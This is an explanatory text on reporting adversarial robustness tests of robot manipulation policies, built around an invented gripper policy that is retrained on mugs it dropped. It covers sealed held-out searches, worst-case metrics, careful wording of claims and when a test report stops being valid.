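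Failure needs a careful definition, because people can disagree about whether the same attempt failed. Three of Kress-Gazit's team watched a robot pour ice into a sink and then tip the cup over while putting it down. Two called the attempt a failure and one called it a success. The team recommends that the person who designed the task write the definition and someone else apply it, because the second person will notice gaps in the wording.

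*RoboLab* (2026) gives a margin of error of about 30 percentage points either way for a success rate near 50% measured over 10 attempts at a task, and about 10 points over 100 attempts. But more attempts can't show whether training the policy again would give the same result. Ankile and colleagues state that each policy in their real-robot results came from a single training run and that the error bars cover only the uncertainty from testing.

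Kress-Gazit and colleagues include a model report that shows why failures need to be grouped by type. It compares two policies that put an energy bar on a tray. One succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts and the other in 14, so the success rates don't show which is better. But the first policy failed mostly by missing the grasp or dropping the bar, while the second picked it up every time and failed only by putting it in the wrong place.

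A report should show the results it excludes. In *Closed-Loop Physics-Based Manipulation Evaluation at a Commodity Price* (2026), five of 200 simulated scenes registered a success after about 0.3 seconds, before the robot had done anything meaningful. Counting those scenes would have given a policy that did nothing a score of 2.5%. The paper names the five scenes, explains the rule that excludes them and gives every score out of the remaining 195.

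If the team has no information for an entry, it should say so. *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) applied its own report card to nine groups of published methods and marked any item it could not find "N/R" (not reported). For seven of the nine groups, it found no counts of safety stops, human interventions or recoveries. A gripper team that can't afford hardware trials should likewise write "none", so that nobody assumes it ran some.

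### The main table

The main results table has a column for each training source and a row for each test source. In this invented example, the gripper team retrained one copy of the policy on failures from search A and another on failures from search B. The team used no failures from search C for training. The original policy and both retrained copies attempted the same mugs, none of which had appeared in training.

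| Source of the test mugs | Base policy | Retrained on A | Retrained on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search A | 20% | 95% | 70% |
| Search B | 25% | 85% | 75% |
| Search C | 30% | 30% | 65% |
| **Average of the searches** | 25% | 70% | 70% |
| **Worst row** | 20% | 30% | 65% |
| Ordinary mugs | 96% | 94% | 94% |

The two retrained policies have the same average, but the one retrained on A did no better than the base policy on mugs from search C. This result matters most because C is the only search that neither policy trained on. The average also depends on which searches the team ran. If the team added a near-copy of search A with the same scores, the policy retrained on A would look better, at 76% to 70%, despite its serious weakness on C.

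This happens with real results too. Of the π0.5 policies that Zhao and colleagues retrained, the one trained on Q-DEG failures had the highest average, but its worst row was 58.00%, compared with 69.17% for the one trained on CMA-ES failures.

Their averages also include the standard tasks, which can hide an improvement on the adversarial sets. After π0-FAST was retrained on random failures, its overall average fell from 52.2% to 49.4% because it lost 28 points on the standard tasks. On the three adversarial sets alone, its average rose from 37.3% to 43.0%. The standard tasks should therefore have their own row outside the average.

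The worst row has problems of its own, because impossible mugs or a few unlucky rollouts can make it too low.

Even the worst row can hide a weakness if each search looks for the most harmful disturbance to the same set of situations. Suppose two searches look for pushes that make the gripper drop each of ten mugs. One succeeds with the first five mugs and the other with the last five. Both rows show a 50% success rate, although a harmful push exists for every mug. Athalye and colleagues and Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend taking the most successful attack on each case before averaging:

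$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{a} J(\pi, x_i, a) \quad \text{instead of} \quad \min_{a}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(\pi, x_i, a)$$

Here J is the policy's success rate with mug xᵢ under the push that search a found for that mug. In the example, the left side is 0% and the right side is 50%.

### An invented report

The following report describes a gripper policy called G2. The policy, the tests and all the numbers are invented.

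| Entry | Report |
|---|---|
| Policy | The team retrained G1 on 32 mugs that it had dropped, plus a tenth of its original training data. It froze the result, G2, and recorded its checksum before the sealed searches began. |
| Withheld and shared | The quality-diversity algorithm, its seeds and all wet mugs stayed out of training. Every search used the same simulator. |
| Testers' knowledge | Two engineers from another project ran the held-out searches. They had not seen the training records and did not know which policy they were running. |
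| Task and bounds | The mug must rise 10 centimetres and stay in the grip for 5 seconds. Handles are 6 to 20 millimetres thick, with variable outline and position. Wet mugs have up to 0.5 millilitres of water on the handle. |
| Budgets | 2,000 rollouts per search, 80,000 in total. Every search finished. |
| Number of runs | Five seeds per search and policy, 20 new rollouts to confirm each failure, one retrained copy. |
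| Failures by mode | On dry mugs, the held-out search reported 60 failures, of which 40 passed every check: 31 handles with a bulge at the top, 8 very thin handles and 1 too close to the mug. Of the other 20, 12 did not recur, 5 came from simulator errors and 3 had the wrong label. On wet mugs, 25 passed, all with the same cause. |
| Controls | The held-out search found a planted grip failure in 8 of 10 runs. A policy trained directly on wet mugs lifted most of the wet mugs that G2 dropped. |
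| Normal tasks | G1 lifted 480 of 500 ordinary mugs and G2 lifted 470 of 500. |
| Hardware | The team printed six of the 40 dry mugs and tried each 20 times. The real gripper dropped five of them more than half the time. It usually lifted the one with the handle too close to the mug. |
| Earlier rounds | One hill-climbing search found 40 mugs that G1 dropped. The trainers received 32 of them. |

| Test | G1 (base policy) | G2 (retrained policy) |
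|---|---|---|
| Replay of the 32 training mugs | 122 of 640 lifts | 621 of 640 lifts |
| Eight set-aside mugs | 84 of 400 lifts | 352 of 400 lifts |
| Fresh search, original algorithm, from scratch | Failures in 5 of 5 searches | Failures in 0 of 5 searches |
| Fresh search, original algorithm, from the 40 old mugs | Failures in 5 of 5 searches | Failures in 0 of 5 searches |
| Held-out search, new algorithm, dry mugs | Failures in 5 of 5 searches | Failures in 4 of 5 searches |
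| Held-out search, new algorithm, wet mugs | Failures in 5 of 5 searches | Failures in 5 of 5 searches |

The team can conclude that retraining fixed most of the failures from the first search, and that five new runs of that search from each starting point found no other failures within 2,000 rollouts. But its test plan claimed that a held-out search would find no mug that G2 drops more than half the time, and that claim is false. The results show no clear improvement on wet mugs.

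The test results differ because the first four rows all depend on the original algorithm, which mostly finds thick handles. The team also ran G1 on the 40 dry mugs that G2 drops. G1 dropped the ones with bulging handles too, so the first search had missed an old weakness. G1 lifted all eight mugs with thin handles, so retraining probably caused those failures.

The small loss on ordinary mugs may be due to chance, since a difference that large would occur about 15% of the time between equally good policies. None of the tests used mugs sampled from real kitchens, so the report does not give a failure rate for real-world use.

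### Wording the claims

Athalye and colleagues recommend making claims specific enough for others to test. Their example for an image classifier gives its accuracy, the largest distortion allowed and the attacker's access to the model. Here are three overclaims, the first about a walking robot and the other two about G2, each with wording that the evidence would support.

| Overclaim | Corrected wording |
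|---|---|
| "Robust to pushes" | "No falls found in 20 searches of 5,000 rollouts each, pushes up to 100 N, in simulation" |
| "Retraining fixed the problem with handles" | "G2 lifted the 32 training mugs in 97% of attempts and eight set-aside mugs in 88%, but a held-out search still found handles it drops" |
| "Three times as robust" | "The held-out search took a median of 1,100 rollouts to find a failure in G2, compared with 350 in G1" |

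Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence isn't more robust just because an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one, so they would object to the third overclaim even if the numbers were right. For a robot without a malicious opponent, a longer search may mean that failures have become rarer, but it may also mean that they are harder for this algorithm to find.

Goel and colleagues give a good example of careful wording in their abstract. They report that retraining improved success by up to 60 percentage points "on those shapes", which is what their replay test measured.

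### Clean results, early stops and broken seals

When no search finds a failure, the report should give the number of searches as well as the rollouts in each. *Physical AI* (2026) gives an upper limit of 13.9% on the failure rate, at 95% confidence, for 20 independent trials without a failure. If each search counts as one trial, the same limit applies after the 20 searches for pushes to the chance that another search with a new seed would find a fall. For the five searches of G2 from scratch, the limit is 45%.

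If the search finds no failures, the report should also include the result of the positive control. "No failures found, by a search that finds a planted failure in eight runs out of ten" is much more informative than "no failures found".

If a search stops early, any failure it found still counts once the team has confirmed it, but an unfinished search that found no failure isn't a clean result. Suppose a computer fault ends two of five searches after 1,400 rollouts. The team should report three complete searches and two incomplete ones, explain the fault, and say whether it reran the incomplete searches. The limit calculated from the three complete searches is 63%, instead of the 45% that five would have given.

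*Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) describes rules for planned early stopping that can reduce the number of trials by up to 32% in one case and 70% in another. If a team uses such a rule, its report should name the rule and state when the team chose it.

If the trainers learn about a sealed test, the date they learned of it matters most. If they learn about the wet-mug test after the team has frozen G2, they can't use it to change G2, so the test is still held out for G2 but not for the next policy. If they learn about it before the freeze, the team should call the test a fresh search and report what the trainers saw and when.

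A failure found after a leak still counts, and it is more worrying because the policy failed even though the trainers had a chance to prepare for the test. A clean result after a leak is much weaker evidence than it would have been before.

### Publishing the failures or keeping them sealed

Publishing the code and models lets others check the work. Only four of the defences that Athalye and colleagues studied came with complete code, and Carlini and colleagues report that rebuilding the defences took five times as long as testing them. They ask researchers to release the exact model they tested along with the code. In the survey of robot hands, the released code for eight papers used a different training objective from the one described in the paper, which readers could discover only because the code was public.

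Kress-Gazit and colleagues also want researchers to publish their test rollouts so others can measure things the original team did not. *Rollout Cards* (2026) proposes publishing the full records and a list of anything left out of the score. Another team could then count G2's failures again under a stricter definition or dispute the rejection of the 20 mugs.

The argument for keeping the mugs secret is that other developers will train on them once they are published, knowingly or not, and the mugs will then no longer work as a held-out test for anyone. Publishing half of the mugs with bulging handles and withholding the rest would help little, because a policy trained on the published half will probably improve on the other half too.

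Sealing whole searches is better than sealing individual failures. Once the trainers have seen a search's failures, keeping them secret no longer protects the team's own next round, so the team should publish them all. It should keep a second search sealed for the next policy and publish only the checksum of that search's plan.

Some companies won't release a policy they sell, but they can still publish the failures and let an outside group run the policy under supervision. This gives readers less chance to find mistakes.

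### When a report expires

The report is no longer valid once the policy is trained further, even if the training was only meant to fix failures on one mug. Athalye and colleagues say that a defence changed after its evaluation needs a new attack designed with knowledge of the change. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* calls for new safety tests after every model update, carried out with the robot acting. Changes to the surrounding software, such as a new filter on the camera images or a different limit on grip force, also invalidate the report.

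New hardware also requires a new test. With softer finger pads, G2 might hold the thin handles but slip off the thick ones. Use on new kinds of objects is easier to overlook because the robot itself doesn't change. If a café starts using G2 for glasses, or for mugs with handles 22 millimetres thick, the report doesn't apply to those objects because they are outside the tested bounds.

A result can become outdated even when nobody deliberately changes the robot or its task. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested a shirt-folding policy that succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts. After someone reorganised the lab, the same policy failed all eight attempts from the same starting conditions. A team can catch this by repeating a small set of standard attempts every week and after any change to the room. If the score falls sharply, the old results no longer apply.

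New evidence can also show that a report is wrong, even if the policy hasn't changed. Carlini and colleagues say that if a defence was reported to have 99% accuracy and later work reduced this to 80%, researchers should quote 80%, because the original result was wrong. If another group finds a thick handle that G2 drops, the gripper team should correct its report and keep the old version available with a note.
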